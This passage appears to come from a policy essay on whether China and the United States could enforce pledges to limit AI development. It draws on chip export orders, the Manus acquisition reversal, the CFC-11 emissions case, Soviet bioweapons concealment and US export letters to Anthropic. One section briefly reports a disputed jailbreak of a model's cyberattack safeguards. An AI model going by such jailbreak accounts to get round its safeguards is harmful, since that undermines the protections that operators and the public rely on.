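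Many Nvidia chips reach Chinese firms by other routes. The Financial Times estimated in July 2025 that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months. Other Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips from foreign cloud companies. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told those companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Both practices evade American limits, but neither proves that anyone defied Beijing. Still, Nvidia's official sales can show only that Chinese firms stopped buying its chips openly, not that they stopped acquiring them.

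Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China in November. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, put the shipments at $2.4 billion. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the halt cast doubt on the licensing arrangement between the US and Chinese governments. It is little evidence of whether Chinese buyers obey their own government, because the seller stopped the shipments.

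On balance the episode supports the argument from command. Some of the richest companies in China gave up hardware they badly wanted because of unpublished instructions. But chips are easy to control. They come mostly from one seller and pass through customs, so the state can block them without relying on anyone's loyalty. Customs can't stop a forbidden training run on chips that a company already owns. The chip orders also served China's goal of building up its domestic chip industry, and officials loosened them after about ten months, when they were doing too much harm to Chinese AI. Officials might find it harder to hold firms to a limit that mainly benefited a foreign rival.

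### The blocked sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Engineers at a Beijing company developed the early version. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore, and on 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, summoned Manus founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from Singapore to Beijing. It questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that Beijing routinely imposes exit bans on people it may investigate. A ban keeps people available for questioning and stops them from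 taking what they know elsewhere, though it does not itself produce any information.

On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported the decision in a single sentence. The order gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), and Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, called it probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign AI acquisition under security review rules that date from 2021. The company could not appeal because the law makes such decisions final, though it gives the parties chances to negotiate beforehand, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis on the legal directory Chambers' site.

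Meta first responded that the deal had fully complied with the law. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that by June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. Tencent and other early investors arranged to buy the company back, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). They paid $2 billion, and Manus resumed business as an independent company under its founders on 1 September, Caixin reported in *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

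Beijing used a one-line order to separate a Singaporean company from its American owner, Meta, in about four months. It had no direct authority over Meta's headquarters, but it was holding two people Meta had just hired, and Meta sells billions of dollars of advertising to Chinese exporters. Either fact could explain why Meta gave in.

The case is weaker evidence that the government can prevent such deals. Manus had moved its staff abroad quite openly, and the authorities intervened only after the company had announced the sale. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 had evidently not deterred its founders. Undoing a deal is also harder than forbidding it. The Chambers analysis questions whether anyone can completely delete data that two companies have shared or separate teams that have merged. If Manus had transferred the weights of a dangerous model, an order to return them would have been nearly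 useless.

### Local officials and favoured companies

Beijing relies on provinces and cities to carry out much of its policy, and they have their own reasons to be lenient. Cheng and Lim describe how Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before any national law settled who was liable for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. In Shenzhen, the delivery company Meituan flew commercial drones from 2021 but didn't receive formal approval from the national aviation authority until 2023.

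Companies cultivate relationships with officials by hiring retired ones and sponsoring events that make serving ones look good. Cheng and Lim cite a study of Chinese firms from 2007 to 2018, based on 6,541 annual observations, which found that firms spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed. The biggest developers also lobby the central government. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to argue for rules that favoured driverless cars. In April 2023 the cyberspace regulator proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which no one could have done. According to Carnegie's history, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, scholars objected in public, and the final version three months later was much milder.

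Sceptics of Chinese compliance conclude from such cases that a favoured AI company could capture the officials who are supposed to restrain it. A city that depends on one developer for jobs and prestige might understate the size of that developer's training runs, or warn it before an inspection. This is a real risk, but the examples don't quite establish it, because none of these companies was defying a clear order from Beijing. The central government wanted driverless taxis and drones, and it often approved local experiments afterwards. It was also right to drop a rule in the spring of 2023 that was impossible to follow.

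Pollution control offers closer parallels, because the central government wanted restraint while local governments wanted output. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in the northern provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Factories in the two provinces were also breaking an international treaty during those years.

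### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010, and governments reported that production had almost ceased by 2006. Then Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues found that someone was making it again. Their 2018 paper in Nature, *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. Air samples from Hawaii suggested a source in eastern Asia.

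A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*. They used monitoring stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which record a spike in the gas when the wind has passed over a source. They then used a computer model of the weather to trace where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from most of western China or much of the rest of the world, so the remainder may have come from elsewhere.

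In mid-2018, The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group in London, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. Eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed to the agency that they used it. One manufacturer told the agency's investigators that local officers phoned him before a municipal inspection so that he could shut the factory.

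No public evidence shows that the central government ordered or knew about the illegal CFC-11 production, so it counts as an unauthorised violation, though local officials helped. Beijing's first response looked feeble. In 2018, inspectors visited about 1,200 foam companies and found CFC-11 at ten. They also closed two illegal production sites and seized roughly 30 tonnes of the gas, less than 0.5 per cent of the estimated yearly increase in emissions. The government then tightened its monitoring of the raw materials and set up new testing laboratories. In 2020, a court in Zhejiang sent the head of a foam company to prison for ten months.

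Sunyoung Park and colleagues, in *A Decline in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China* (2021), estimated that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China fell to 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes a year below the level of 2014–2017 and lower than before the violation began. Enforcement may not explain the whole decline, because emissions of related chemicals had started to fall one or two years earlier. This suggests that production was already falling in 2017 or 2018, perhaps before the first paper appeared. Foam that the factories had already made may hold up to 112,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11, which will leak out for decades.

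### The power to stop and the knowledge of what to stop

China's government clearly had the power to close a foam factory in Shandong in 2013, but apparently it didn't know that it needed to, or local officials kept it from finding out. If k is the chance that a government learns of an unauthorised violation in time, and s is the chance that it can stop one it knows about, it will stop a share k × s of all such violations. In an invented example, a government that can stop 95 per cent of the violations it knows about, but learns of only 10 per cent, stops 9.5 per cent of the total, while a weaker government that can stop only half of those it knows about, but learns of 60 per cent, stops 30 per cent.

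Ignorance also weakens deterrence. A firm that would lose nine times as much from being caught as it gains from cheating will still cheat if it thinks the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent. A foam maker who expected a phone call before each inspection could reasonably think his chance was lower than that.

Beijing should know far more about its AI developers than it knew about foam makers. Only a few dozen developers are serious, they need import licences for foreign chips, and they mostly buy electricity from state-owned grid companies. For a very large training run inside China, k may be quite high, and the government could raise it further by requiring developers to register such runs before they start. k is probably lower for runs in rented foreign data centres, runs on smuggled chips, and work that a company has split into small pieces. Better knowledge would lower b, although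 a government could also use it to protect its own secret programme.

The rival would be in a worse position than with CFC-11, which the wind carried from China to instruments in Korea and Japan. Scientists there could publish their findings without anyone's permission, and Beijing learned from foreigners what its own provinces had not reported. A training run leaves no such trace in the air, so if a Chinese firm broke an AI pledge without its government's knowledge, Beijing would be unlikely to learn of it from foreign monitoring stations.

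## How state command can conceal violations

The operators of the factories that released CFC-11 were hiding the emissions from the Chinese government as well as from foreigners. But a government that wants a violation can use its powers to help hide it.

A closed state can stop a secret from leaking at almost every step between an employee and a foreign government. Managers divide the work so that few people know its purpose, and they give everyone else a cover story. Security officers control documents and watch who talks to whom. Travel limits keep those who know the purpose away from foreign embassies, censors remove what they might publish at home, and arresting one person who talks deters others. Democracies have used some of these methods, notably in the Manhattan Project, but they would find it much harder to use all of them at once, in both civilian and military institutes, through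 decades of peace.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. By the time the treaty came into force in March 1975, the Soviet government was already expanding the kind of programme it banned. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971, when scientists persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce germs that made better weapons than natural ones. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) called an "ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical enterprise".

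Ken Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told the US Congress that more than 60,000 people were working on Soviet biological weapons by the late 1980s. As Biopreparat's first deputy director, he had been responsible for about 32,000 of them at 40 sites. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes figures of 70,000 and 40,000 to him. The programme held hundreds of tons of anthrax formulation. President Boris Yeltsin banned the programme in April 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

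According to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), Biopreparat used layers of cover stories. It told local people that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian to make this believable. It told staff with more access that they were developing permitted defences against germ weapons. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. Two departments of the KGB, the Soviet security service, guarded the records and controlled all communications in each institute.

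Censorship made the violation harder to recognise. Pravda, the Communist Party's newspaper, announced that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles that set out what it banned. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty. Scientists at the military institutes knew about it, but their superiors assured them that the Americans were cheating too.

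Layers like these can greatly reduce the number of people able to leak. At the lowest of Grimes's leak rates, a secret shared by 60,000 people would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of leaking between March 1975 and October 1989, when the first senior insider defected. If the share who knew was the same as the share with top clearance at Vector, there were only about 430 insiders, and the chance falls to between 2 and 3 per cent. The real number of insiders was surely higher, because staff could guess. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for. But Grimes took his rates from American secrets, and a Soviet employee who guessed correctly had far fewer people to tell.

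### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a closed city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the south of the city. Soviet officials instead said that the victims had caught the disease from infected animals, mostly by eating meat that private traders had sold illegally.

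News of the disaster got out fairly quickly, but it was garbled. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, traced the first report to a Russian-language émigré newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979. Fuller reports in early 1980 described an explosion and about a thousand deaths. American analysts went back to satellite images from the spring of 1979 and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. During 1980 they concluded that the laboratory was the source. They were right about that, but they wrongly attributed the later deaths to contaminated meat because they did not know that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause illness.

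Several independent scientists doubted them, most prominently Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence. The US government had also accused the Soviet Union's allies of spraying a fungal poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Research by Meselson and others undermined that charge, which made the Sverdlovsk charge look weaker too. In April 1988, three Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak toured the United States and showed photographs of diseased intestines to more than 200 specialists. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. The next year, he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the physicians' account.

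The Soviet press began to challenge the meat story in 1990, under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness. In *Military Secret*, published in the weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta, Zenova (1990) demanded an investigation, and physicians from Sverdlovsk told reporters they doubted the official explanation. In May 1992 Yeltsin, who had been the Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause.

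That summer Meselson finally got permission to take a team to the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from gravestones, interviews with relatives, a government list of the dead and pathologists' notes. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team got weather records from an archive in Colorado, where the KGB could not confiscate them. The records showed that the wind blew along that line for most of Monday 2 April and very seldom for the rest of the month.

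American intelligence took about a year to identify the source, but the best-known independent expert considered the false account plausible until at least 1989. Scientific proof of the source appeared 15 years after the outbreak, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. It did not prove a violation, because Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram of spores might have escaped, an amount that defensive research could explain. American analysts thought the release was much larger, and Alibek said the compound had been making anthrax on an industrial scale.

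### The defector

The Soviet government lost control of the larger secret when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, travelled to France on business in October 1989. According to the obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik*, he slipped away from his KGB minder and went to the British Embassy in Paris. Zilinskas put the defection in March, but other accounts agree on October. Western officials were cautious about his story at first because they knew little about him, and Alibek confirmed it only after defecting in 1992, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*.

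Pasechnik's information reached the rival governments without going through the press, and they did not publicize it. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in Moscow on 14 May 1990. A defector can therefore raise the probability of detection even where there is no free press, and months of questioning will reveal far more than an article could.

But the single exposure took about 14 and a half years, which suggests an annual detection probability near 7 per cent, although one case can give only a very loose estimate. If that figure for ordered violations replaced the 20 per cent in the first worked example, the controlled state's discount after three silent years would be 9.8 per cent rather than 7.1. If the American suspicions of 1980 count as detection, the wait was five years and the rate is about 20 per cent. Those suspicions were correct, but they did not convince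 sceptical scientists or stop the programme.

### Secrets kept from the leaders

Concealment on this scale also weakened the leaders' control. By November 1986 the Politburo, the Party's highest body, was setting deadlines for destroying the stockpiles, but the military and Biopreparat won repeated extensions into 1990, according to the University of Maryland presentation. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published Kremlin papers from this period. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West slightly more about Sverdlovsk, but backed down when the defence minister objected. The day after the ambassadors' protest, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Gorbachev a memo. Hoffman considers it highly selective, and concluded that officials had lied to each other and to their president. In August the foreign minister,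 Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

A state can have great power over its citizens and much less over its own security agencies. A leader might sign an AI pledge sincerely and then receive false reports from the agency that is breaking it. Gorbachev is not a clear example, because he let the cover-up continue after May 1990, so the violation counts as ordered from then on, if not earlier. Secrecy also kept President Clinton uninformed about American biodefence projects, but reporters exposed them four years after the first one began.

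### Russian doping

The Russian state ran its doping programme in a similar way, though the programme broke the rules of international sport rather than an arms treaty. *The independent person report* (McLaren, 2016) found that the Sports Ministry directed the manipulation of athletes' test results with active help from the FSB, the KGB's main successor. The Moscow laboratory concealed positive results. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff swapped athletes' samples, using a method the FSB had devised to open supposedly tamper-proof bottles. More than 1,000 competitors in over 30 sports were involved in or benefited from the scheme over five years, according to *Russian doping conspiracy benefited over 1,000 competitors* (Phillips, 2016). The scheme defeated an inspection system with sealed samples and accredited laboratories because the state controlled the building where the testing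 took place.

The people who exposed the doping left Russia to do so. Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for the national anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya, a runner, went abroad before German television broadcast their evidence in December 2014. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow and Sochi laboratories, left for the United States in November 2015 and became McLaren's main source. Exposure took a few years instead of 14 or more. One likely reason is that Russians could by then leave by plane, whereas Pasechnik needed an official trip and a moment when nobody was watching him.

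### The ring magnets

A government that cannot hide a violation may still deny knowing about it. Between late 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese company sold ring magnets to the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's secret nuclear programme. Eurasia Review's *China’s Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* puts the number at 5,000. The magnets fit the bearings of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iran Watch's *China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation (CNEIC)* identifies the seller, the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, as the import and export arm of the state's nuclear corporation. China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Its negotiators pointed out that ring magnets were not on the treaty's list of controlled items. American officials conceded this but said the sale broke the treaty's spirit.

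China would neither confirm nor deny the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*. Its officials said any such deal would have been too routine to interest top leaders, and senior policymakers assured Washington they had not known about it. American law required sanctions only if China had "willfully" exported the technology. Secretary of State Warren Christopher found no proof that senior officials knew, and on 10 May 1996 the State Department announced, instead of sanctions, that China had promised not to help nuclear facilities outside international inspection. By October the Washington Times was reporting another secret sale to Pakistan, according to WISE (1996).

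Beijing's claim could have been true. The order was worth only about $70,000, and similar magnets go into stereos and windscreen wipers. The National Security Archive (2004) suggested that the central authorities may have lost track of such firms as China's market economy grew more complex. But the seller was state-owned, and its customer was one of the world's most sensitive nuclear sites.

In the first worked example, a reputation for tight control makes such an excuse harder to believe. If the rival discovers a single breach within a year, the chance that the government ordered it is about 57 per cent in the controlled state and 30 per cent in the open one. The controlled state has fewer disobedient firms to blame. If it pleads ignorance, it also has to argue that its control is weaker than it implied when it asked others to trust its pledge.

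The Clinton administration accepted the excuse anyway, which shows that an unconvincing denial can work when the accuser would rather not act. The administration was reluctant to impose sanctions because it expected China to retaliate, perhaps against American companies, and the lack of proof gave it a reason not to.

Beijing could more credibly claim not to have known about a violation by a private AI developer than about one by its own nuclear corporation, especially if the violation were a small training run in a rented data centre abroad. That claim would be hard to believe if the run were huge and took place inside China on chips that Beijing had licensed.

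### China's missing AI critics

A Chinese engineer who knew of a forbidden training run would have few independent people to tell. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) argued that AI provokes little open opposition in China because the government under Xi has crushed the independent groups that would organise it, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that a proposed national identity system would extend state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censors have also removed articles asking whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world.

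Wang, writing about public debate rather than how to detect a broken treaty, described the absence of investigative journalists, public-interest lawyers and campaign groups. In an open country, an engineer with evidence of a broken treaty would take it to these people. Without them, the engineer would have to go to officials or foreigners.

Officials might well listen to a report that a company was cheating its own government. Wang noted that they tolerate complaints about scams and lost jobs, especially when critics frame them as matters of responsible governance. A Chinese court also recently ruled that a company could not fire a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over the job. Reporting an unauthorised violation would help Beijing stop it, though the rival might never hear of it. If the government had ordered the violation, reporting it to officials would be dangerous and useless.

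Wang warned American negotiators not to mistake the quiet in China for consent. The quiet is not evidence of compliance either, since the Chinese press would be equally quiet whether China kept a pledge or broke it. She also pointed out that AI helps the censors, because it can recognise coded language and catch a post before it spreads.

### Leaks from closed states

Defenders of authoritarian pledges can point to good examples of closed states leaking anyway. Émigrés reported the Sverdlovsk outbreak within about six months. A member of China's political establishment leaked internal documents on the mass detention of Muslims in Xinjiang, which The New York Times published in 2019. Foreign reporters also learned of China's unpublished orders to stop buying Nvidia chips. Chinese AI researchers travel and publish far more than Soviet weapons scientists did, and many have former classmates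 in American laboratories. Beijing seems to see these contacts as a risk. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

These leaks are a reason for a rival to set the detection probability above zero, but the rival should interpret them cautiously. The chip orders went to several companies and hurt a foreign supplier, so many people knew of them and some had a motive to complain. A secret training run could involve only one developer and a few hundred vetted staff. Leaks from closed states are also hard to check. The first detailed reports from Sverdlovsk overstated the deaths roughly fifteenfold, and for years nobody could go there to correct them.

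Second, if nobody believes a government's excuses, it must answer for its firms' violations as well as its own, so it has more reason to prevent them. A rival can strengthen that incentive by announcing in advance that it will treat any breach by a Chinese developer as Beijing's. American sanctions law did the opposite in 1996 by making the penalty depend on what senior officials knew, which rewarded them for not knowing. It is fair to ask a state that can reverse a $2 billion company sale in about four months to supervise a few dozen developers, although strict responsibility would be harsh on a government that had honestly been deceived.

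However, responsibility deters cheating only if discovery is likely enough. At an annual detection probability of 7 per cent, the rough Soviet figure, a government would be better off complying only if being caught would lose it more than 13 times what it gained from cheating. In Gan's example of a pause in frontier development, the loss is only about twice the gain.

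## How far the US government can direct AI firms

In June 2026 a private letter from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from every customer in one evening. This counts against the case for trusting authoritarian pledges, which assumes that a democratic government needs years of legislation and litigation to control an AI developer. But the letter relied on an export law, and the government has no comparable power over training.

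### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, saying it would need a licence to transfer Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the text. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with safeguards against cyberattacks. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

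The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the shutdown that night and said the company's other models would stay available.

The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) gave both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a dangerous jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable when asked. Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. If Sacks was right about the request,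 Anthropic refused it when it was informal and then, within hours, obeyed a legal order that it thought was a mistake.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence and takes effect without a published rule. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chip technology to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds for this letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence agencies in countries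 such as China and Russia.

The department stretched both powers. It had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export. It had also never used the military intelligence rule against foreigners from every country.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

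Members of Congress from both parties objected. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The four asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether other developers should expect similar letters. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued.

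The government had eased the order by then, after daily talks with the company. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June (Willison, 2026). Anthropic added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and said it would give the government access to future models before release, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

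The order lasted 18 days and left the government with more influence over Anthropic's releases than it had before. Other companies noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An executive order earlier that month had created a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. Backed by that warning, the voluntary scheme has much in common with the informal instructions Chinese firms receive.

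### What the order did not reach

Lutnick's letter controlled who could receive the two models. Anthropic's American staff could keep using them, and nothing in the published text stopped the company from training a larger one. That gap would matter a great deal if training were capped, because a developer can benefit from an unreleased model by having it write software or do AI research.

The Commerce Department could discourage oversized training runs by refusing export licences for any model above the ceiling. A company that cannot separate its foreign customers from its American ones would then be unable to sell to either. This might deter a firm that trains models to sell them, but not one that wants a powerful model for its own use.

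Export law also gives the government leverage over a laboratory's foreign staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that even a narrow control on model weights would affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including researchers needed to fix the safety problem. The threat of such a control is powerful, but enforcing it for long would damage an industry the government wants to keep ahead of China's.

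### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic resisted a different part of the government that year. Its terms for military customers prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the second implied that the company was essential to national security.

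Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and eight civilian agencies issued orders to do so, most within hours. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

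The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, a federal judge blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, that the company had been entitled to a hearing beforehand, and that the designation was arbitrary. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the other law and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

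In practice, the split meant that Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude in their other work, as MeriTalk explained in April. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

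The government could therefore punish Anthropic, but it could not make the company drop the two restrictions. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, reinstating the punitive measures would cost Anthropic several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

A firm's power to refuse can also make a pledge more reliable. A supplier that won't let its model run autonomous weapons makes it harder for the government to order a violation of the Shenzhen understanding, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put the Pentagon's demands into newspapers and court records that any foreign government could read. But this protection is weak. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and there would have been no lawsuit if the Pentagon had gone to a more willing supplier. The court also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing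 its restrictions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

### The pause in cryptography research

The closest American precedent for a limit on AI research itself is a request from the National Security Agency. Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical flaws in some internet encryption while testing unreleased models. They told the government and disclosed the discoveries in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December.

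By then The New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that Google had paused too. Its sources, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had effectively stopped in November. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

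The joint statement did not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, and agreed that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the reports are right, the companies complied with the request while publicly disputing the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's Sam Altman was more accommodating, and said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research.

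The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them. The government tried and failed to control encryption software in the 1990s. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted that the new approach would fail too, because foreign AI companies could do the same research freely (杨, 2026, *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制*).

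The episode suggests that leading American developers will stop a line of research when an intelligence agency asks them to, even without a published order. Chinese firms responded similarly when officials told them to stop buying Nvidia chips. But both governments were protecting their own interests, so neither case shows that firms would accept a limit that mainly benefited a foreign rival. Giving up some code-breaking research is also a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than giving up its next large model.

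### Powers that exist and powers that need a statute

Existing law gives the president several ways to pressure a developer, but none clearly allows the government to forbid a training run.

| Power | What it could do for an AI pledge now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Keep models and weights from foreigners | Training, and use by American staff; authority over remote access is disputed |
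| Defense Production Act | Require companies to report large training runs | No clear power to prohibit them |
| Procurement law | Exclude a company from government contracts | Little effect on a firm that can do without them |
| Voluntary testing scheme | Show officials a model before release | An unwilling developer can decline |

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A president could try this again without new legislation, and the reports would help the government discover violations it had not authorised. But if a developer reported a run above an agreed ceiling and refused to cancel it, the president would need statutory authority to stop it. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, when it ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even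 in wartime.

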